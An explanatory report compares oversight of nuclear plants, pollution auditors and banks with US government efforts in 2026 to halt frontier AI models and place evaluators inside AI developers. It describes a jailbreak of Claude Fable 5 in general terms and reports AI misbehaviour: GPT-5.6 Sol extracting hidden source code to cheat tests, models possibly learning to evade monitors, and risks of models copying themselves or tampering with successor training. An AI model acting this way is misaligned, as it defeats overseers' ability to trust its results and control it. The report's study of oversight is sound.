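That is around $13 million per reactor, which is a lot to attribute to a third of a percentage point. Remote plants may also find it harder to recruit good operators, which would produce the same pattern regardless of who inspected them. But the finding fits what happened at Davis-Besse. Being on site every day helps only if inspectors recognise warning signs, and the resident inspectors there saw the boric acid without realising what it meant.

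### Who pays the auditor?

The best evidence on independence comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution board.

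The system already had most of the usual safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. Each team could audit at most 15 plants a year and had to be recertified every two years, and an auditor who filed false reports could be struck off. But staff at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently selling reports without measuring anything.

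*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the pollution board that changed the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants instead of letting the plant choose. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the measurements at the same places, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

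The colleges also checked some of the plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. In 29% of cases at these plants, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked believable. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did.

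Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a dirty plant as clean. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from changed incentives rather than from recruiting more honest people. About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants had cut pollution the most, probably because the pollution board kept its harshest penalties for them and now received accurate reports about them.

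The researchers introduced all the changes together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because higher pay without checks would leave auditors free to take bribes as well, and checks alone would do little while auditors could still win customers through a reputation for leniency. About 30% of eligible plants filed no audit in either year of the trial, although the share was similar in both groups.

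In the Gujarat trial, a second team could also measure the same chimney again with the same instruments, which exposes individual false reports as well as differences in averages. The FAA and Boeing inspected different aircraft in their trial, so they could compare only totals. An engineer's opinion that pilots will react within four seconds is harder to recheck than a smoke reading, unless the regulator runs its own test.

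Boeing still nominates and pays its certification staff, although the FAA can now reject a nominee. In this respect they resemble the old Gujarat auditors more than NRC resident inspectors.

### Bank examiners who saw the problem

Large American banks have examiners on site all year, much as nuclear reactors have inspectors. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest banks, asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to review its performance. His 2009 report found that examiners deferred too much to the banks and were slow to press their concerns. It also described a culture at the New York Fed that valued consensus so highly that staff hesitated to speak up, and objections weakened as they passed up the hierarchy.

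The report relied on interviews conducted after a disaster, when it was clear which warnings had mattered, and it did not compare these examiners with others who worked off-site. It is good evidence that examiners were deferential, but only weak evidence that working alongside the bankers made them so. Some of the deference was to the examiners' own superiors, which moving them to another bank would not have changed.

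Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, grew very quickly and failed on 10 March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve Board (2023) published a review of its own supervision. The Board blamed the bank's managers and directors first, but it also found that supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the weaknesses they did identify. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

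Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who led the review, also blamed a policy change that had made supervisors less assertive. Bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, found these conclusions the most interesting in the review and also the vaguest. They suited Barr, who was preparing stricter rules and had not been in office when the policy changed. The 31 warnings are harder to dismiss because they show that supervisors had already independently identified much of what was wrong.

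Supervisors could keep issuing warnings to Silicon Valley Bank without ever having to decide what would happen if the bank ignored them, so it carried on by default unless somebody was willing to start an argument. More inspectors or better data would have done little to prevent this part of the failure. A reactor's licence, by contrast, requires a shutdown if the firm does not repair a broken safety pump in time.

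### Safeguards with evidence, and safeguards by custom

The evidence is strongest for stopping firms from choosing and paying their own inspectors, and for repeating some of the inspectors' work without warning. The Gujarat trial tested these measures together, and they changed both what auditors reported and what factories emitted. The repeat checks need not be numerous, since the colleges in Gujarat redid only a fifth of the measurements. Japan's nuclear regulator refuses to cross-check companies' earthquake calculations, although repeat checking is one of the few safeguards that has been tested in an experiment.

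There is also good evidence for keeping enough supervisors, since lenders around Dallas took more risks within months of losing supervisors. There is weaker evidence for keeping experienced ones. Nobody seems to have tested automatic deadlines for unresolved findings in a trial. The case for them comes from failures such as Silicon Valley Bank. A deadline can also force a needless halt when the finding is wrong.

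Regulators rotate inspectors mostly out of custom. Bank supervisors and the NRC have both limited postings to several years, reasonably assuming that familiarity dulls judgment. Gujarat had a three-year limit, but its auditors cheated anyway because their next client would also want a favourable report. Rotation also has drawbacks that its supporters tend to overlook. If an inspector needs one to two years to learn a plant, they work below full ability for 20% to 40% of a five-year posting. When the NRC began moving experienced regional inspectors to plants, 17% of its reactor inspectors left within a year, compared with 3.5% the year before. The GAO advised the NRC to encourage moves without requiring them, send resident inspectors to other plants for about two weeks at a time, and change their supervisors every three years.

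The Dallas episode supports bringing in outsiders for short, intensive inspections while the permanent inspectors stay. This adds a fresh view and keeps what the permanent inspectors have learned. The 250 visitors who arrived in 1986 knew nothing about the lenders, and the growth in risk stopped. They came in large numbers after two years of neglect, so their success does not show that newcomers do better than people who know the firm.

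Cooling-off periods, which stop officials from joining a firm for some time after regulating it, have even less direct evidence behind them. They address job prospects but not a shared outlook, and Agarwal and his colleagues found no sign that job prospects explained bank examiners' leniency. They may still be worth having where one official can decide a firm's fate. But if federal employees accept lower pay partly because a better job may follow, a ban on that job makes government work less attractive, and an agency that imposes one will have to raise salaries or settle for fewer good applicants.

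## What did the US government rely on when it tried to stop AI systems in 2026?

A warning from Amazon led the US government to force two of Anthropic's AI systems out of use in June 2026. The government had no inspectors at Anthropic, and government testers saw new AI models only because developers agreed to show them. Bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors, by contrast, know a good deal about a firm before anything goes wrong there.

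### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Customers normally use it over the internet, while the model itself stays on computers the developer controls. By 2026 the best models could find security flaws in software, an ability that can help companies fix their own programs and criminals break into other people's.

Developers therefore add safeguards to block harmful uses of a model. They train the model to decline dangerous requests, and they run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block those that look harmful. A jailbreak is a way of getting past a safeguard, usually by wording a request unusually. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) grades jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak gets the model to do one thing it should have refused, while a universal one unlocks a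 class of harmful help.

Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. Anthropic believes a jailbreak that only gets answers to requests in this margin does little harm. The June dispute was largely about whether Amazon had found such a jailbreak or a worse one.

Before release, developers let outside teams measure what a model can do and try to break its safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both do this work. Such testing can find jailbreaks but cannot show that none are left. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), by January 2026 testers had made 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's methods over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though they found narrower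 ones. A month later AISI developed a new attack method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

### From release to shutdown in three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending software against attack. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and company staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

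Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic, their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and the company disabled both models that evening. Most of what is known about the preceding hours comes from anonymous sources whose accounts differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official said that officials talked with Anthropic for hours early on Friday but failed to persuade it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call giving the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At least five other companies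 had also raised concerns with senior officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, which cites Axios.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged on the record that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said the jailbreak was not a serious risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Amodei told officials that the problem was limited and specific, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, because the government looks better if Anthropic rejected reasonable requests, and Anthropic looks better if it never had a proper chance to respond.

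### An order about foreigners that reached everyone

Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to the two models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. He did not order the company to switch anything off. Under the "deemed export" provision in US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. The licence requirement therefore applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

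The requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by disabling the models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not mention. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, an American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable 5.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, in which its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The department has fairly regularly sent such letters to firms selling semiconductors to particular buyers in China, but none had been this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. An official can issue one quickly and without publishing reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, the under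 secretary who runs the bureau, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed this letter and did not need to.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown saw some factual basis for the military intelligence concern, given the models' reported capabilities, but knew of no precedent for using that rule to control access by every foreigner in the world.

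It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of software as outside its controls if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to let the bureau control remote use. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never receives the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The department's best reply is probably that a rival could use distillation, training its own model on a very large number of another model's answers. The essay counters that the export rules do not treat sharing compiled software as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the original code.

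On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives wrote to ask the Commerce Department about what they called a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### What did Amazon's report prove?

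Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, and that it had worked out for itself which report prompted the order. A senior White House official said anonymously that the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings. That claim comes from a Politico story relayed by the website We Got This Covered, so it is several steps removed from anyone who did the verification.

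Even if the claim is accurate, "verified" could mean two things. The NSA may have repeated Amazon's prompts and seen Fable 5 find the flaws, which would show that the jailbreak worked. Or it may have compared Fable's results with those of other models, which would show whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Anthropic never disputed that the prompts worked, only that they mattered.

The company ran its own tests and reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It then asked eight models to reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit, and all eight did, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If these results are right, the order, which was meant to keep the capability from foreign adversaries, withheld nothing that this jailbreak would have given them, because a Chinese model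 could do the same work.

Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, and its post includes no prompts or success rates. Finding a known flaw is also easier than finding a new one, particularly if the question points to the right part of the code. But anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test, because the other models were already on sale. John Bailey accepted the company's point in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He argued that the government could not tell a new risk from an old vulnerability in a more powerful product.

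There is still serious reason for concern, because Amazon's researchers may have shown only a small part of what their method could do. The important question was whether the method would also unlock the advanced hacking skills that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. Officials believed that it unlocked dangerous capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said that it reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. Neither side has published a test of how far the method could go.

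The government's fullest statement on the record came from Kessler at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported in July. He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, elsewhere in the department. He did not describe what CAISI had tested before 12 June, so his answer establishes that the government had testers but not that they had reached a conclusion when Lutnick signed.

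### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of the model reaching the wrong hands and that appropriate safeguards were in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the concerns about jailbreaks. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

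Mythos 5 came back first, although it had the weaker safeguards. That makes sense if officials were relying on who the users were, since a trusted organisation does not need to jailbreak anything. The NRC also vets people, but it would not normally let a firm restart a reactor just because the operators were trustworthy. Vetting users is a reasonable way to control a tool for a few dozen organisations, but it does not help officials judge a product that anyone can buy.

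For Fable 5, the government needed evidence about the safeguards themselves. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block Amazon's method and said it worked in more than 99% of cases. The news site CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%. The difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. At 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic said that anything that got through would lack the detail an attacker needs. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from people writing and repairing ordinary code.

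CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards before the department lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but the company is the only source for that verdict and benefited from it. Lutnick confirmed that the government had taken part in the review, writing that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

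If CAISI did rate the old safeguards so highly, its opinion is awkward for the government, which had stopped Fable 5 because of them. But a strong safeguard can still have one weakness. CAISI could settle the matter by publishing its results, perhaps without the prompts that would help an attacker. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, and nearly two weeks later Bailey wrote that there was still no official notice of what had triggered or ended the restrictions.

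### Scoring the Fable case

The government was better equipped to lift the halt than to impose it, based on the six requirements for reaching an independent judgment in a crisis and acting on it.

| Requirement | Stopping the models, 12 June | Letting them return, 26–30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Weak: a report from another company | Better: CAISI could test the safeguards directly |
| Staff | Present in government, but their part in the decision is unclear | Met: CAISI's researchers took part |
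| Own tests or models | Unproven: one anonymous claim of an NSA check | Partly met: CAISI ran tests but published no results |
| Legal power | Effective, on disputed grounds | The same disputed power |
| Protection from pressure | Weak | Weak |
| Speed | Met: about a day after the reported warnings | 18 days to full release of Fable 5 |

The most useful raw data were probably Anthropic's records of how people used Fable 5 during its three days on the market. They might have shown whether anyone besides Amazon's researchers had discovered the method and what they had done with it. Anthropic's account does not mention officials asking for those records. The NRC has its live data feed to get this kind of raw data, and the NTSB can subpoena a firm's records.

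The government had technical staff, but the officials who signed the order were in a different office. This can work well if the specialists' conclusion reaches the person with the legal power. At Davis-Besse, what the resident inspectors knew about the boric acid did not fully reach their colleagues. As of June 2026, nobody outside the government can tell whether the specialists reached a conclusion or, if they did, whether Lutnick received it. The wider pool of expertise was also shrinking. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects computer networks and other critical systems, had lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had asked that agency, the NSA and the Treasury to set up a voluntary testing process, but that process did not yet exist when Lutnick acted.

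Officials did stand up to the firm they were halting, which the NRC failed to do at Davis-Besse. But a regulator also needs protection from people who want a halt for the wrong reasons. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label unconstitutional. Some observers suspected that the June order continued this dispute, which Sacks denied, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Amazon's warning makes the suspicion somewhat less likely, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from exaggerating. Officials can answer such suspicions much more easily if they publish a technical reason instead of sending a confidential letter.

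Stopping Fable 5 on 12 June may still have been reasonable. If officials thought the model might give anyone with an account the hacking skills of Mythos 5, the possible loss was large enough that even a modest probability could justify halting it for a few days while the NSA and CAISI ran tests. But the halt also caused a lot of needless disruption. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that allied governments lost Mythos without warning while they were using it to find flaws in their own critical systems.

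The length of the halt is harder to defend. Anthropic said on the first evening that other models could find the same flaws. Government testers could probably have checked that within a day or two by giving the same code to models already on sale. If they had confirmed it, the only remaining reason to keep Fable 5 off the market would have been the chance that Amazon's method could do more than Amazon had shown. Testing that would have taken longer, perhaps the full 18 days, but officials have not said that they spent the time on it.

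### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had shown officials what the models could do, and the officials had asked it to limit the release. OpenAI described the arrangement as a "short-term step" towards wider release within weeks. It also complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

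The government issued no public order, so there was no legal document to challenge or stated ground to examine. The NRC's confirmatory action letters also rest on a firm's agreement, but the NRC publishes them, so anyone can read what a plant must do before it restarts. OpenAI had also just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. Kessler himself linked that action to voluntary cooperation in July, when a congressman asked what would make the next developer cooperate. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

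The limits on GPT-5.6 ended a few days after those on Fable 5, again without an official explanation, so it is impossible to say what, if anything, officials had found in OpenAI's models. They saw GPT-5.6 before the public did, which is a considerable advantage over the Fable case, because delaying a release does not take a tool away from people who already depend on it. There may have been other cases. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), the Axios journalist Jim VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew.

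### The NSA and the pause in cryptography research

The government's next known attempt to stop AI work targeted research, in a subject the agency behind it knew extremely well. Encryption protects bank payments, messages and passwords with mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. According to VandeHei, from the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress on such problems than expected. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

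The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and to leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The New York Times reported the request on 3 December, citing people familiar with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters then reported, from two unnamed sources, that Google had paused too. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), which carried the Reuters story, says that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had almost stopped in November. VandeHei was less certain that all the companies had complied.

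The two companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and started adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They neither confirmed nor denied a pause, but argued against one, saying that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Because they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose, outsiders can infer little from their silence on the request.

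The NSA was in a much stronger position than the Commerce Department had been in June. A weakness in a cipher is a mathematical claim, so the agency's mathematicians can check the argument, or run the attack on a shortened key, without trusting the company that found it. The NSA could therefore probably judge the weaknesses themselves independently, even though the evidence came from the firms. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and handle an encryption crisis.

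The agency depended on the companies in two other ways. It needed them to report their discoveries, which is presumably why it is now considering a rule that would let it see any significant finding first. It also needed a forecast of how soon a model might turn a weakness into a working attack, and even a mathematician who understood the cipher perfectly would need access to the unreleased models to check that forecast.

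The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications but also breaks other countries' codes, so it benefits from weaknesses that only it knows about. The International Atomic Energy Agency advises governments to separate nuclear regulators from the bodies that promote nuclear power for a similar reason. In this case, the NSA's conduct counts against the suspicion that this conflict swayed its judgment, because on 2 December it publicly urged everyone to move to the newer encryption, sooner than the companies had expected.

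People who accept the NSA's mathematics can still disagree with the pause, because its merits also depend on how far Chinese laboratories are behind American ones. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' work, and a company that has stopped working on an attack has less to steal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government was right to make the decisions in this area. The security expert Christopher Soghoian replied that foreign companies would simply do the research themselves, and that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic lost nearly two months of work, and noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause would use up most of the time that defenders have to replace the old encryption. The pause would do less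 harm and give more protection if Chinese laboratories are further behind in this field.

The proposed rules would also require government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Some non-American cryptographers could have their own results classified and lose the right to see them. Cryptographers usually catch errors by attacking one another's published work, so secrecy that keeps a weakness from China would also leave fewer people able to notice if the NSA had misjudged it.

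## Who can examine AI developers from inside today, and who can order a halt?

When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, no government official worked inside the company. Outsiders from private research organisations now work there and at OpenAI, at the companies' invitation. The officials who can lawfully stop a model work outside the companies and still depend on developers for most of what they know about unreleased systems.

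### Why evaluators wanted to be inside

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way. Sol is one of the GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI at first limited to a small group of partners. METR usually reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It could not settle on a figure for Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

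METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted the cheating as failure. If it counted the cheating as success, the estimate was more than 270 hours, well beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR trusted none of these numbers. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores. OpenAI had shared those scores, so METR relied on the firm's data despite its expertise and its own tests.

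METR also took some reassurance from the cheating, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving and the company had told METR about it, which suggested that worse behaviour would also come to light. But METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Testing the finished product cannot show whether a model behaves well or hides its misbehaviour, and METR wrote that finding out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

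Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the fullest case for that access. Apollo studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. It argues that some of the most serious dangers arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release, when the model might set up unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on company procedures that testing a model can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo's example is the recent breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development than the point at which an outside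 tester would have received a version of the model.

Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its argument is still sound, and it resembles the NRC's reason for stationing inspectors at reactors in the 1970s, which was that they could see the plant itself instead of the company records that visiting inspectors saw.

### METR's desk at Anthropic

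In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others, and called such access the key step in making any promise to slow AI development verifiable.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, citing TechCrunch, reported that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

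METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up any right to block them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in a few preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly that it thinks a redaction is unjustified, provided it does not reveal what was removed. But Anthropic decides whether something falls into one of the categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other outside evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

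Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in the largest banks, but bank examiners have a legal right to be there and report to an authority that can penalise the bank.

The first large product of METR's inside access came out three weeks later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. These staff did about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

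METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement, based on Anthropic's version of a public index of test scores, gave 1.9. Reasonable alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models lowered the result to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders could not have produced most of this assessment, because the evidence on staffing, computing power and internal AI use stays inside the company.

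METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the assessment. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors move faster. For this assessment it had the right to remove anything non-public, which is much broader than the predefined categories it announced in October. The difference may be because the work began before that announcement. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

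An official who read the report in November would therefore have had a better source than Anthropic's own word, but not a basis for an independent technical judgment, because the official would have been trusting METR without seeing the evidence, as officials used to trust the company.

The access did let METR disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, METR accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company attributed this to what it expected from future models, not to anything it had observed in current ones,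 so it did not concede the point about July. The timing also does not prove that METR changed anyone's mind.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise of employee-level access on 12 September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations and said the agreements fulfilled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The government has not made the accord law.

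Each organisation gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for its task. That can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's control over them or their successors. The team is to test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that tough tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that someone would notice the reasoning behind an attempt.

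METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can choose its own priorities within that run, and will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed. The two have also provisionally agreed that METR will test the monitors themselves. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project in which Transluce staff spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

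Goodfire, the fourth organisation, analyses what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down, which is at least some evidence that Goodfire is independent. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of all four organisations, but he wrote that access agreed task by task did not meet Altman's September pledge, and he feared that OpenAI was retreating from it.

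Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects what readers can conclude. It may not publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that.

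This last rule is the weakest part of the arrangement. Conversations with staff are valuable because an engineer may know something that no document records, but Apollo will find those conversations the hardest to confirm independently. A worker at an American nuclear plant can take a concern to the resident inspector without going through a manager. Congress gave the staff of aircraft manufacturers' certification units a similar right to talk to the FAA and barred the companies from preventing it.

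On 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The restrictions might leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Apollo could complain publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls meta-transparency. This right makes it harder for a company to restrict an evaluator quietly and still take credit for the evaluation, but the evaluation may still fail. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that without enough access and resources, and without influence on real decisions, embedded evaluation "may not amount to much".

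### Can a guest check its host?

The writer SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few people, and had no authority that Anthropic could not take away. He published this on 16 September, a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which settle only part of his complaint.

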